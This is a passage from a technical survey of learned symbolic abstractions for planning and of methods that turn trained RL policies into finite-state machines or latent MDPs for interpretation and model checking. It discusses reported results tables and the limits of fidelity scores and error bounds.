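Without help, Pix2Pred failed to propose key predicates and labeled cluttered scenes inconsistently, so it could not learn a usable model. On the physical robot, Wang and colleagues gave 1 point for success on the first attempt, 1/2 point on the second and 1/3 point on the last. UniPred averaged 0.78 for table cleaning and 0.87 for retrieval, compared with 0.87 and 0.95 for a person who chose the robot's skills one by one, with the same perception and skills.

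The language model mostly makes learning faster. In simulated tasks with satellites, blocks and tools, UniPred learned three to four times faster than IVNTR, with a similar success rate. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of the skills and known predicates from the prompt, learning took more than three times as long, but success on new tasks hardly changed. When they used the language model's first draft of the predicates without refining it with feedback from data, success on new tasks fell from 94% to 25%, averaged over four simulated domains.

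All the vision-language systems in the table used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so newer models may label scenes much better. UniPred's limits come more from its design, which assumes that each skill has a single predictable symbolic effect, that the robot can observe everything relevant, and that nothing happens by chance.

*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) relaxes the assumption that each action has an immediate effect. Its predicates are short Python programs that query a vision-language model, and its models include processes that continue without the robot, such as a jug filling under a tap. Each process has conditions, an effect and a random delay, so the planner can have the robot do something else while it waits. After one or two training tasks, each with one demonstration, and a few rounds of practice, the system attempted 50 new tasks in each of five simulated environments,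 with more objects than in training. It solved nearly all of them in three environments and more than 80% in the other two. Some failures in the water-boiling environment occurred because the system had learned that water spills when nothing is under the tap, but not that it also spills when the jug is full.

### Falling back on continuous search

If the symbols lack a distinction that every successful plan needs, trying another symbolic plan does not help, but a system can search over continuous states instead. *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data* (Dogangun, Kilic et al., 2026) does this with a simulated robot arm that learns from 160,000 random actions on up to four blocks, without demonstrations or a language model. Its symbols are binary codes that a neural network computes for single objects and for pairs, and uses to predict how far each object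 will move.

Restricting the network to binary codes makes its predictions less accurate. Its average error was 3.34 cm, compared with 2.01 cm for the same network with continuous codes. Dogangun and colleagues therefore train both versions, using the binary one for symbolic planning and the continuous one to check the plans.

A released block might settle on top of another or slide off, depending on differences of a few millimeters that the symbols don't capture. Each operator therefore lists all the effects in the data with their frequencies. The system makes 100 copies of the operators, draws one effect for every operator in each copy, and runs a classical planner on each copy. Starting with the most frequent plan, it uses the continuous network to predict where the objects would end up, and accepts the first plan whose prediction is within 7 cm of the goal. If no plan passes, the system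 searches directly over continuous states with the same network.

The table shows success rates by the number of random actions used to create the goal. A trial succeeded if all the objects ended up within 5 cm of their goals.

| Actions | Most frequent effect only | All effects, 100 copies | With continuous fallback | With fallback and replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 55% | 82% | 91% |
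| 3 | 34% | 44% | 74% | 85% |
| 4 | 28% | 36% | 67% | 80% |
| 5 | 22% | 29% | 60% | 72% |

The fallback added about 27 percentage points for two actions and 31 for five. These differences are approximate because the symbolic planners were tested on 100 problems per setting and the full system on 50. In replanning, the robot tries again after a failed attempt, observes the blocks after its first action and makes a new plan from there. Continuous search solved almost all the problems that replanning recovered. Symbolic planning usually failed because no learned operator covered the required change, and observing the blocks again does not add an operator.

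Continuous search alone succeeded about as often as the full system, with no statistically significant difference, so the benefit of the symbols was speed. The system solved about 60% of problems with symbols, taking 0.006 seconds on average, compared with 0.93 seconds for continuous search. The 60% is probably a share of solved problems only, because symbolic planning alone succeeded in just 47% of all trials. The problems that fell back to continuous search were harder and took about six seconds whether or not the system tried symbols first. For four blocks, the average planning time fell from 8.6 to 4.8 seconds.

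The check before execution was fairly reliable. Of the symbolic plans it accepted, 94% succeeded, and of those it rejected, 91% would have failed. But the continuous network was trained on the same random actions as the symbols, so rare events missing from those data can cause errors in the symbolic planner, the check and the fallback.

### Symbols that make the rest of the problem easy

With a fallback in place, poor symbols mainly waste time, so we can judge a symbol by how much computation it saves. Pan, Liu and Mao (2026) propose such a standard in *What Makes a Good Symbol for Hybrid Discrete-Continuous Planning?* They call a set of symbols solver-sufficient if fixing the symbols' values makes the remaining continuous problem easy to solve, and if trying all the values still finds the best solution to the original problem.

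The first application is to problems that combine on/off choices with linear equations. A robot pushing a block, for example, makes an on/off choice for each contact point and a continuous choice of how far to move. Once the on/off choices are fixed, the rest is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But 18 possible contact points allow up to 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. A common shortcut, called relaxation, lets each on/off choice take any value between 0 and 1, but the answer may then include half a contact, which the robot cannot carry out.

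Relaxation is safe for some sets of constraints because the linear program always has an optimal solution in whole numbers. This holds if the coefficient matrix is totally unimodular, meaning that every square submatrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1. Pan and colleagues look for a few sums of the on/off choices that, once fixed, leave constraints of this kind, and they use these sums as the symbols.

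One of their examples has four on/off choices, z1 to z4. One constraint limits z4 − z3. Two sums, z3 + z4 and z1 − z2 + z3 + z4, affect the continuous motion, so the algorithm starts with them as its symbols. It then runs a loop of the same kind as counterexample-guided refinement:

1. It checks the coefficients and finds a problem in z4 − z3 and z3 + z4, whose determinant is −2. If the constraint requires z4 − z3 ≤ 0, the first symbol is 1, and the cost favors z4, the relaxed answer is z3 = z4 = ½.
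2. It checks whether the problem comes only from how it has written the symbols. Subtracting the first sum from the second leaves z3 + z4 and z1 − z2, which carry the same information in a simpler form. The half-contacts remain possible.
3. It makes z3 a symbol of its own. The symbols are now z3, z4 and z1 − z2. With these fixed, relaxation can no longer produce a fraction in the best solution, so the algorithm stops.

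The three symbols have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations of values, compared with 16 for the original four choices. The reduction can be much greater in larger problems if a few symbols are enough. Finding the smallest set is a hard problem, so the loop may return more symbols than necessary.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks. The table gives each method's success rate and its speed relative to solving the whole problem without symbols. The CoCo method predicts all the on/off choices and then solves for the continuous part.

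| Task | Solver-sufficient symbols | CoCo | Pix2Pred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a T-shaped block with four pushers | 1.00 at 4.81× | 0.75 at 3.57× | 0.88 at 0.03× |
| Pulling a block with a hook | 1.00 at 3.07× | 0.63 at 3.18× | 0.88 at 0.09× |
| Packing a shelf | 0.94 at 2.77× | 0.75 at 1.39× | 0.94 at 0.08× |
| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 0.88 at 1.53× | 0.69 at 2.70× | 0.94 at 0.05× |
| Turning a cuboid | 0.94 at 1.34× | 0.81 at 1.61× | 0.88 at 0.04× |
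| Turning a pen | 0.88 at 1.94× | 0.75 at 1.28× | 0.75 at 0.01× |

In the four-pusher task, one of the invented symbols records whether the pushes turn the block clockwise. Pix2Pred's symbols included "rotation error small", which describes the state but does not specify which pushes to make. IVNTR reached 0.88 at 0.15 times the baseline speed on this task. On every task, every earlier method for inventing symbols was slower than using no symbols.

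The success rates are less decisive than the speeds. For turning the cube, IVNTR, Pix2Pred and a solver without symbols all reached 0.94, while the new method reached 0.88. Every success rate in the table matches a whole number of successes out of 16, so this difference may be a single trial. The comparison also favors the new method, which was designed for these equations. A person must specify the possible contacts and their effects before its loop can start, whereas UniPred and IVNTR learn from demonstrations. The new method's symbols are sums over the contact points of a particular object, so they do not carry over to new objects the way On(x, y) does.

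Pan and colleagues also used the method to examine human-defined choices. They wrote nine versions of the four-pusher task, with 127 on/off choices in total, and measured how often fixing the invented symbols also determined each choice. Choices that the symbols usually determined tended to matter more for success and to have a clearer meaning for people. For example, pushing the bottom of the T's stem mattered more than pushing a corner of its top bar, because neighboring pushes could replace the corner push. This suggests why some familiar concepts help a planner, though the evidence comes from one task.

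### Symbols for a learned objective

A trained neural network has no explicit on/off choices, so Pan and colleagues treat its scores for possible actions as a landscape in which lower points are better. A solver that moves downhill can get stuck in a poor valley, so they let it climb up to a small amount, τ, above the lowest point it has reached. A region needs no further symbols if the solver can get within τ of the region's lowest point from anywhere in the region.

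Suppose the landscape has a valley of height 0.3 on the left, a valley of height 0 on the right, and a ridge of height 1 between them. With τ = 0.25, a solver in the left valley cannot make the 0.7 climb over the ridge, and if it stays, it is 0.3 above the right valley, which is also more than τ. The algorithm therefore cuts the space at the ridge and adds a symbol that records which side a state is on. With τ = 0.3, the left valley is within τ of the right valley's height, so no symbol is needed.

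The algorithm finds valleys by running many descents from random starting points. Before making a cut, it takes more samples near the ridge to look for a lower way across. If every region passes the test, one descent per region is enough to get within τ of the best score overall. But the algorithm checks only the points it has sampled, so it could miss a valley between them.

Pan and colleagues applied this to an existing diffusion policy, a network that produces robot motions by gradually removing noise, on five tasks. On four, success changed by at most 0.01. On the fifth, in which the robot pushes an object into a target pose, the average number of descents needed to come close to the best score fell from 10.3 to 2.4, but success dropped from 0.94 to 0.84. A guarantee about the network's score does not extend to the task, because the action with the best learned score may not be the one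 that works best.

Varying τ on this task further weakens the case for symbols. With τ = 1, the algorithm created no symbols and had a success rate of 0.94. With smaller values, it created two to six symbols and its success rate ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. The number of symbols also grew with the planning horizon, from 4 at four steps to 8 at sixteen, while the success rate fell from 0.84 to 0.63. If each symbol has two values, the number of possible regions grew from 16 to 256. On an obstacle-avoidance task, where the main decision is which way to pass, the algorithm needed only two symbols at sixteen steps and had a success rate of 0.94.

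People can also use the symbols to steer the policy. Pan and colleagues had a vision-language model watch videos of the robot's behavior in each region and describe it, for example as "pushing from outside". A person could then choose a description, and the solver would search only the matching region. For two preferences in the avoidance task, every run succeeded, and 94% and 100% of runs followed the preference. In the pushing task, 75% and 83% of runs succeeded, and 75% and 81% of the successful ones followed the preference.

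## Turning a trained policy into a small state machine

Someone who already has a trained policy may only want to know what it does. They can then group the states of the Markov chain that the policy produces, so that the grouped chain is small enough to read but still predicts the policy's behavior.

### Grouping states that the policy treats alike

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, call such a chain an Abstract Policy Graph. Each node is a set of states in which the policy takes the same action, and each arrow gives the probability that this action leads to another node. Their algorithm needs a deterministic policy, its value function and a set of recorded transitions, which can come from training. It also needs yes-or-no features for sorting the states, though the policy itself may use the original continuous values. It works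 as follows:

1. Discard every transition in which the agent took an action that the current policy would not take.
2. Sort the remaining transitions into one group per action.
3. In each group, score every feature by how strongly the value depends on it.
4. Split the group that has the highest score on the feature responsible, and score both parts again. Stop when no score exceeds a threshold ε.
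5. Set the probability of each arrow to the share of transitions from one group that end in the other.

The score of a feature f in a group c is the size of

I_f(c) = (q_0 − q_1) × √(p_0 p_1)

where p_0 and p_1 are the shares of the group in which f is false and true, and q_0 and q_1 are the average values of the states in those two parts.

Suppose a robot drives forward in every state of a group, and the average value is 8 with a full battery and 4 with a low one. If the battery is low in half of the recorded states, the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2, and a threshold of 1 splits the group. If the battery is low in only 1% of them, the score is 4 × √0.0099 ≈ 0.4, and the group stays whole, even though the average value still differs by 4 between a full and a low battery.

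The splits also describe each node. A recorded state belongs to a node exactly when the policy takes that node's action and the features used in the splits have that node's values. Topin and Veloso tested this on a simulated factory where an agent makes items from other items. In one graph, a node contained all the states in which items 2 and 3 were present, and its action was to make item 1. Item 1 requires exactly those two parts, so a person could check the node against the factory's rules.

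With 15 items, the factory has 32,768 states. Given transitions from a tenth of the possible starting states, the graph correctly identified whether a feature mattered in a given state more than 93% of the time. Its predictions of future actions were consistently correct in a deterministic factory. In a stochastic factory, they became less accurate with each further step, because an arrow's probability is an average over all the states in a node. The graphs stayed small even when the factory had more than a billion states.

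The factory's states were already lists of facts, so these results provide little evidence about positions or images, for which someone would first have to choose the features. Splitting by value can also leave states with equal values but different futures in the same group. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes graphs that can be built without a value function. To build one, you replace each state with a simpler description, then estimate how often the agent takes each action there and where the action leads. This requires no assumptions about how the agent works internally.

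### Policies with memory

A graph over present states is not enough for a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers from one step to the next as its memory. The same observation can lead to different actions, depending on what came before. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert such a network into a Moore machine. This is a finite set of memory states, each with a fixed action, and a table that gives the next memory state for each observation. The conversion has six steps:

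1. Run the trained network and record its memory vectors and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for the memory and one for the features, whose codes consist of units that can only be −1, 0 or 1. These are the quantized bottleneck networks.
3. Insert both into the original network, so that all memory and observations pass through the codes.
4. If performance has dropped, fine-tune the result to match the original network's action probabilities.
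5. Run the new network and record which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code. Each distinct code becomes a symbol in the table.
6. Minimize the machine by merging memory states that have the same action and lead to matching states under every observation. Merge observations that always have the same effect.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on small tasks for which they knew the correct machine. In one set of tests, they recovered it in all but one case, where the quantized network was 98% accurate and the minimized machine had 50 states instead of 10. On a task of recognizing strings of symbols, a network with 96% accuracy produced a machine with 115 states instead of 4. Small quantization errors can therefore make a machine many times larger than necessary.

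They then applied the method to six Atari games. The table shows the results for codes with 64 units for memory and 100 for observations.

| Game | Original network's score | Score after inserting the codes | Score after any fine-tuning | Memory states | Memory states after minimizing | Observations after minimizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 20 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
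| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 94 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 32 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 520 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

Minimizing did not change any of these scores. The Freeway machine always moves up. The Bowling machine has only one observation symbol, so it ignores the screen and plays a fixed sequence of actions that ends in a loop. In Pong, the current observation alone determines the next memory state, so the machine needs no memory.

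Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Program Machine Policy*, use the same extraction to show how a trained network switches between short, readable programs.

### What minimizing hides

A machine with only four states can still be hard to understand. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that a single state of a minimized Pong machine covered screens that look very different to a person. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise objects that minimization ignores which states a user would consider different.

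Danesh and colleagues therefore start from the full machine, which had up to 2,479 states in their tests, and simplify only the drawing. They replace each run of states that has no branches with one arrow, and combine parallel arrows. This leaves the decision points, the states from which the next step depends on the observation. One Pong machine with several hundred states had a single decision point, where it entered one of three loops at the start of each round. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.

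To test whether such choices matter, they removed branches one at a time, sent the machine down the most common branch instead, and kept each change that did not lower the score. In all seven Atari games they tried, this eliminated every decision point. A fixed list of button presses was enough, because these versions of the games contained no randomness.

The two analyses thus describe Pong in opposite ways. The minimized machine chooses its actions from the screen and needs no memory, while the pruned machine plays a fixed sequence regardless of the screen. Both score 21, the maximum. When the game unfolds the same way every time, the screen and the elapsed time can each be determined from the other, so the score cannot show which one the network relies on.

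Minimizing can shrink a machine so much partly because the table has gaps. The Breakout table has 1,898 rows and 1,874 columns, or about 3.6 million entries, and most of those combinations never occur in play. Koul and colleagues used a standard algorithm that handles incomplete tables and can merge two states as long as no recorded transition contradicts the merger. This is harmless if every game is the same. In Lunar Lander, where episodes vary, one full machine with 1,389 states scored 204.9 and its minimized version with 19 states scored only 147, probably because some landings reached combinations missing from the table.

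The simplified drawings worked best for small control tasks. For pole balancing, the pruned machine had four states and achieved a perfect score. It mostly alternates between pushing left and pushing right. It switches from left to right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, and back depending on both velocity and angle. Velocity and angle are also the first two quantities in the rules that Sammut and Michie derived from BOXES.

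The Lunar Lander machine was much harder to read because pruning left 1,321 of its 1,389 states and 230 of its 249 decision points. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes passed mostly through different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that their extraction method may be inadequate, or that the network may really store many separate action sequences and follow whichever best fits the current situation.

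### Controllers with a chosen number of states

In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) limit the size of the machine in advance. They train a recurrent policy on a partially observable task and extract a finite-state controller made up of a few memory nodes. The current node and observation determine the probability of each action and each next node. One node can therefore produce different actions for different observations, whereas a Moore machine needs a separate state for every action.

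The comparison covers two extraction methods, neither of which uses the trained network's internals. Alergia, an algorithm for learning automata, arranges the recorded runs in a tree, so that runs with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges nodes if the actions that follow them show no statistically significant difference. The size of the resulting state machine depends on the data.

The researchers' own method, SIG, trains a second network to imitate the recorded actions. At each step, a Gumbel-Softmax layer pushes this network's memory toward one of N nodes, where the researchers choose N. A program then feeds the network every combination of node and observation and records the outputs in a table. Unlike the bottlenecks of Koul and colleagues, this design allows random memory updates and limits the number of memory states.

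The table compares the controllers with the neural policy and with Saynt, a solver that works directly from a model of the task. The first four rows show expected reward and the last three show the probability of reaching the goal, so higher is better in every row.

| Task | States | Saynt | Neural policy | Alergia (nodes) | SIG, 3 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 |
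| Rocks | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 |
| Network, smaller | 17,000 | −10.45 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5) | −7.70 |
| Network, larger | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 |
| Intercept | 130,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6) | 0.99 |
| Evade | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 |

The controllers kept most of the neural policy's value and did better than Saynt on the five larger tasks. A model checker can compute the controllers' values exactly from the task's model, while the neural policy's values are estimates from simulation.

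Hudák and colleagues set a limit of three nodes for SIG, so the node count doesn't show how much memory the original network uses. The controllers are also more complex than their node count suggests. Evade has about 158,000 possible observations, so a table for three nodes can have up to 474,000 rows, which a model checker can work with but a person cannot read.

A small memory can also be too restrictive. In a harder set of tests, one controller had to work for a family of related tasks. On an obstacle-avoidance problem, the gap between the neural policy and the extracted controller widened as the policy improved. When the researchers let the imitating network use continuous memory instead of nodes, it matched the neural policy, which shows that the limited memory caused the gap.

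In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) avoid this loss by keeping a neural network alongside the machine. Their system, ENAP, can start from a pretrained robot policy. It clusters the policy's internal features into observation symbols and groups similar histories into nodes. Each arrow stores the average action the policy took there, and a second network adds a correction based on the camera image.

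ENAP outperformed FLOWER, the policy from which it extracted the machine, on two simulated five-stage tasks. It completed all five stages in 96.8% of attempts on one task and 28.2% on the other, compared with 90.6% and 15.9% for FLOWER, and it had 39% fewer parameters. But these scores measure the machine and the network together. Where the graph branches, the network's correction helps determine which branch the robot follows, so a reader can see the options in the graph but not the reason for the choice.

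### What a fidelity score leaves out

Fidelity is the share of steps on which a discrete model chooses the same action as the policy. Even a model with high fidelity can disagree with the policy at least once in most episodes. If disagreements were independent across steps, a model with 95% fidelity would have a 0.95^100 ≈ 0.6% chance of matching the policy on 100 steps in a row. At 99.9% fidelity, the chance would be about 90%.

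Real errors tend to cluster in unfamiliar situations. A model that disagrees with the policy at every step of one episode in twenty, and nowhere else, also has 95% fidelity if the episodes are equally long. It matches the policy throughout 95% of episodes, whereas a model with independent errors at the same average rate would do so in only 0.6% of 100-step episodes. Both models have the same average fidelity, and that average doesn't limit how badly a model does in the worst case.

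A few rare steps can greatly affect the score. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The machines extracted by Koul and colleagues never did this, so the game timed out, and the best of them scored 423 instead of 773. If the network pressed the button for this purpose once in 2,000 steps, a machine that missed only that step would still have 99.95% fidelity. The codes reconstructed this situation poorly, even though their training data included random actions to make it more varied.

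The result also depends on whether the original policy or the discrete model chooses the actions during the test. If the policy acts and the model only predicts, the test covers only states that the policy visits. Once the model acts, a single wrong action can lead to states where nobody has compared the two.

A disagreement may also be harmless, so Hudák and colleagues measure how much value a controller keeps instead of how often it matches the policy's actions. This is the right measure if the controller will replace the policy, but a poor way to judge how accurately it describes the policy. The pruned Atari machines, for example, kept their scores even though the researchers had deliberately changed the machines' behavior.

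### The same actions from a different computation

Even a machine that matches every action may not work the way the network does. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) studied this in a setting where the right answer is known. They wrote a small program that adds binary numbers on a grid by reading one cell at a time, writing a symbol and moving. They then trained recurrent networks to imitate what the program read, wrote and did, without showing the networks its internal states.

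For one type of network, one extraction method groups memory vectors that lie close together, then merges groups until each symbol leads from a given group to a single next group. If this produces a contradiction, the method starts again with a smaller grouping distance. Another type of network is trained so that its transition probabilities are nearly 0 or 1, and the most likely transitions become those of the machine.

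The original program has 11 states, while the two extracted machines have 22 and 17. Papazov and colleagues prove that all three take exactly the same actions for binary numbers of any length. Someone who mistook the 22-state machine for the original program would therefore see distinctions that the program doesn't make.

Agreement on a limited set of inputs shows even less. They also constructed a 14-state machine that takes the correct action at every step for all numbers of up to three digits, giving 100% fidelity on the whole range of training inputs, but stops too early on some longer numbers. They prove that no general method can calculate how long the test inputs must be to guarantee that two such controllers always agree. This is because the unlimited grid serves as extra memory.

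The proofs about addition apply to the extracted machines. Where a machine was extracted by grouping a network's memory vectors, extending the proofs to the network itself requires assuming that no further run would change the extracted graph. In one test the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it. Some of the networks, trained on numbers of at most three digits, also matched the program for about 50 million consecutive steps while adding 5,000-digit numbers.

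The bottleneck method has an advantage here because its codes sit inside the network and carry the information the network uses, whereas Alergia and SIG learn only from observations and actions. But fine-tuning changes the original network, and minimizing the machine then merges codes the network keeps separate, so a small final machine is again mainly a summary of behavior. A more direct test would be to replace the network's memory with a typical vector from another state of the machine, then check whether the network's later actions change as the machine predicts.

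## Checking a policy through its discrete model

A model checker is a program that computes whether a finite model satisfies a given property, or the probability that it does. It covers every path through the model, including those too rare to appear in a few thousand test runs.

The program checks a policy by analyzing the Markov chain that the policy produces. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes the simplest case, in which the MDP is known and the policy is deterministic. Checking the chain does not require the reward.

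Suppose a chain for the pole task has four cells: upright, leaning, fallen and finished. From upright, the next cell is upright with probability 0.98, leaning with 0.01 and finished with 0.01. From leaning, the policy recovers with probability 0.9, and otherwise the pole falls. If u and l are the chances of eventually falling from upright and from leaning, then

u = 0.98u + 0.01l
l = 0.9u + 0.1

so u = 1/11 ≈ 0.09. This answer is exact for the chain. But if the real chance of falling from a lean is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the real value of u is 0.17.

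### When the answer applies to the real system

Every fact used in the property being checked must have the same truth value in all states of a cell, and the policy must act the same way in all of them. A trained network may act differently within a cell, so the usual solution is to deploy a simpler policy whose only input is the cell.

The model's transitions must also be exact, as in a bisimulation, or have errors within a known limit. One approach learns the transitions from experience and estimates the error. Another starts from known equations and lists every cell the system could enter next.

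### Learning a model from the policy's runs

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021), in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, take the first approach, for environments whose dynamics are unknown. They run a trained policy π and record its states, actions and rewards. A variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs probabilities over codes, then learns five things from these records:

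- an encoder φ that turns each state into a string of bits
- a transition model T_φ over the codes
- a reward model R_φ
- a distilled policy π_φ, which imitates π but sees only the code
- a decoder that reconstructs a state from its code

If the actions are continuous, the system also learns a short list of abstract actions. The codes and their transitions form a small MDP called the latent MDP.

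Some bits are reserved for labels, the facts that a property can mention. In the pole task, two of the nine bits record whether the cart's position and the pole's angle are safe. The encoder copies these bits directly from the state, so all states in a cell have the same labels.

Training minimizes the sum of two terms, called the distortion and the rate. For a task with discrete actions, they are

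distortion = −E[ log P(s′ | c′) + log π_φ(a | c) + log P(r | c, a) ]
rate = E[ KL( φ(· | s′) ‖ T_φ(· | c) ) ]

where c and c′ are the codes of the present and next states. The distortion is high if the decoder reconstructs states badly, or if the distilled policy and the reward model give low probabilities to the recorded actions and rewards. The rate is high if the latent MDP, with π_φ choosing the actions, predicts the next code badly.

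Minimizing the rate can make the codes collapse. In the pole task, training on uniformly chosen records left only two codes in use. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by starting with no weight on the rate and a bonus for using many codes, then gradually raising the weight and removing the bonus. They also replay some records more often, such as those with rarely used codes.

The guarantees apply only to the distilled policy π_φ, not to the original network π. Because π_φ can reach states that π never visited, Delgrange and colleagues suggest training π from random starting states or letting π_φ choose some of the actions during data collection.

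### Estimating the errors

To measure how accurate the latent MDP is, they run the distilled policy in the real environment and average two errors over the states and actions that occur:

L_R = E | R(s, a) − R_φ(φ(s), a) |
L_T = E TV( P(next cell | s, a), T_φ(· | φ(s), a) )

The local losses are L_R, the average error in the reward, and L_T, the average total variation distance between the real and modeled probabilities of the next cell.

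Each recorded step shows one next cell, not the probabilities of all of them, so L_T cannot be computed directly. Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper limit on it instead. With c_t for the cell at step t, the estimates from n steps are

L̂_R = (1/n) Σ | r_t − R_φ(c_t, a_t) |
L̂_T = (1/n) Σ [ 1 − T_φ(c_{t+1} | c_t, a_t) ]

The two-cell model of the reversing cart gives a 0.9 chance of staying in the same half at each step. Out of every ten steps, the cart stays on nine, which add 0.1 each, and crosses on the tenth, which adds 0.9. The average, L̂_T, is 0.18, which here equals the true L_T. When the next cell really is random, the estimate is too high. For a fair coin and a perfect model of it, L_T is 0 but L̂_T is 0.5.

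Both estimates are within ε of the quantities they measure, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

n ≥ ln(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. The experiments used ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, which requires 33,424 steps. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Successive steps of a run are not independent, because a pole that leans now will probably still lean a moment later. The proof treats them as independent in the long run, so the true confidence may be lower than 99.5%.

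### From losses to values

If the reward is slightly wrong at every step, and the model sometimes predicts the wrong cell, the errors add up over time. Let Q be the value of an action when the distilled policy acts in the real environment afterwards, and Q_φ the value computed in the latent MDP. With probability at least 1 − δ,

average |Q − Q_φ| ≤ [ (L̂_R + ε) + γK (L̂_T + ε) ] / (1 − γ)

The average is over the states and actions that occur under the distilled policy. K is a scale for the latent values, and one can calculate it from the latent MDP. Since Delgrange and colleagues scale rewards to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, K is at most 0.5/(1 − γ).

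For a property such as "the cart reaches an unsafe position", the value is a discounted probability, in which an event at step t counts for γ^t. Rewards no longer matter, and the bound becomes

γ (L̂_T + ε) / (1 − γ)

For the two-cell cart with γ = 0.9, this gives 0.9 × 0.18/0.1 = 1.62 for reaching the right half, even without the sampling error ε. No two probabilities can differ by more than 1, so the bound gives no information. The actual average error is about 0.08. (The theorem also assumes that the system settles into a single long-run distribution, which this cart does not, but the arithmetic is the same.)

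Sampling error alone can make the bound useless. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, this error adds 0.99 to the bound even if the estimated loss is zero. Reducing that amount to 0.05 would take about 13 million steps.

The experiments covered five simulated control tasks, with latent MDPs of 512 to 65,536 states. The distilled policies eventually matched the returns of the originals. The reward losses were low, but most of the transition losses were between 0.2 and 0.6.

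### The Wasserstein version

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, change what training minimizes. The earlier system reduced the local losses only indirectly, through the rate and the distortion. The new objective includes them:

reconstruction error + L_R + β (W + L_T)

During training, L_R and L_T are averages over the states that π visits. W is the Wasserstein distance between the transitions that occur in the long run under π and those that the latent MDP produces under π_φ. Reducing W brings the distilled policy's behavior closer to the original's. Two extra networks estimate the Wasserstein terms, and β sets their weight.

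The codes no longer collapse, so this version does not need a gradual schedule or special replay. It also predicts the bits of the next code in sequence, with each bit depending on those before it. The earlier transition model treated the bits as independent. Suppose the next state is a goal half the time and unsafe the other half. Independent bits would give a probability of 1/4 to a state that is both, even though this never happens.

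The new version needed up to ten times fewer training steps. Its distilled policies quickly approached the original returns in all five tasks, while the earlier version sometimes needed its full training budget. The table shows the models that Delgrange and colleagues chose for verification, with γ = 0.99. The value gap is the difference between the simulated and computed values at the start of an episode. The last column gives the reachability bound, calculated from the transition loss without sampling error.

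| Task | Latent states | Training steps | Reward loss | Transition loss | Value gap | Discounted chance of failure | Bound on its average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 512 | 120,000 | 0.005 | 0.40 | 3.71 | 0.032 | 39.6 |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | 1,024 | 232,000 | 0.014 | 0.38 | 2.84 | 0 | 37.8 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | 8,192 | 430,000 | 0.035 | 0.65 | 2.22 | 0.002 | 64.3 |
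| Lunar Lander | 16,384 | 320,000 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.070 | 13.0 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 8,192 | 370,000 | 0.027 | 0.54 | 4.33 | 0.035 | 53.4 |

These bounds are all far above 1, so none of them limits the chance of failure. For Lunar Lander, the bound would fall below 1 only if γ were under about 0.88, and then a failure ten steps ahead would count for less than a third as much as an immediate one. The table therefore offers experimental evidence, such as the small value gap for Lunar Lander, that the models are fairly accurate, but no useful guarantee about failures.

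The discounted figures also make a policy look safer than it is. In Lunar Lander, failure means that the episode ends without a safe landing. If every failure came at step 200, each would count for only 0.99^200 ≈ 0.13, and a discounted value of 0.070 would mean that the lander fails about half the time.

To check a single property, it is simpler to run the distilled policy and count failures than to analyze a latent MDP. About 30,000 independent episodes are enough to estimate a failure probability to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence. But a latent MDP lets a person ask new questions without running more episodes.

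Later work on learned world models cites this approach, including *Deep SPI* (2025) and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026). The approach remains unusual because it does not require known dynamics. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics.

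The exception is checking single decisions, which needs no model of the environment. For example, a tool can take a range of sensor readings with an obstacle straight ahead and determine whether the network could choose to drive forward on any of them. Marzari and colleagues describe these tools as the most mature, but the tools cannot show whether a series of acceptable decisions ends in a crash. Researchers do not yet have standard benchmarks for checking whole runs.

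### Listing every possible next cell

When the dynamics are known, a finite model can list every cell the system could enter next, so there is no need to estimate probabilities. Belamfedel Alaoui and Saoud (2024), in *How to discretize continuous state-action spaces in Q-learning*, do this for a deterministic system s′ = f(s, a), dividing the states into cells of width η and the actions into intervals of width μ.

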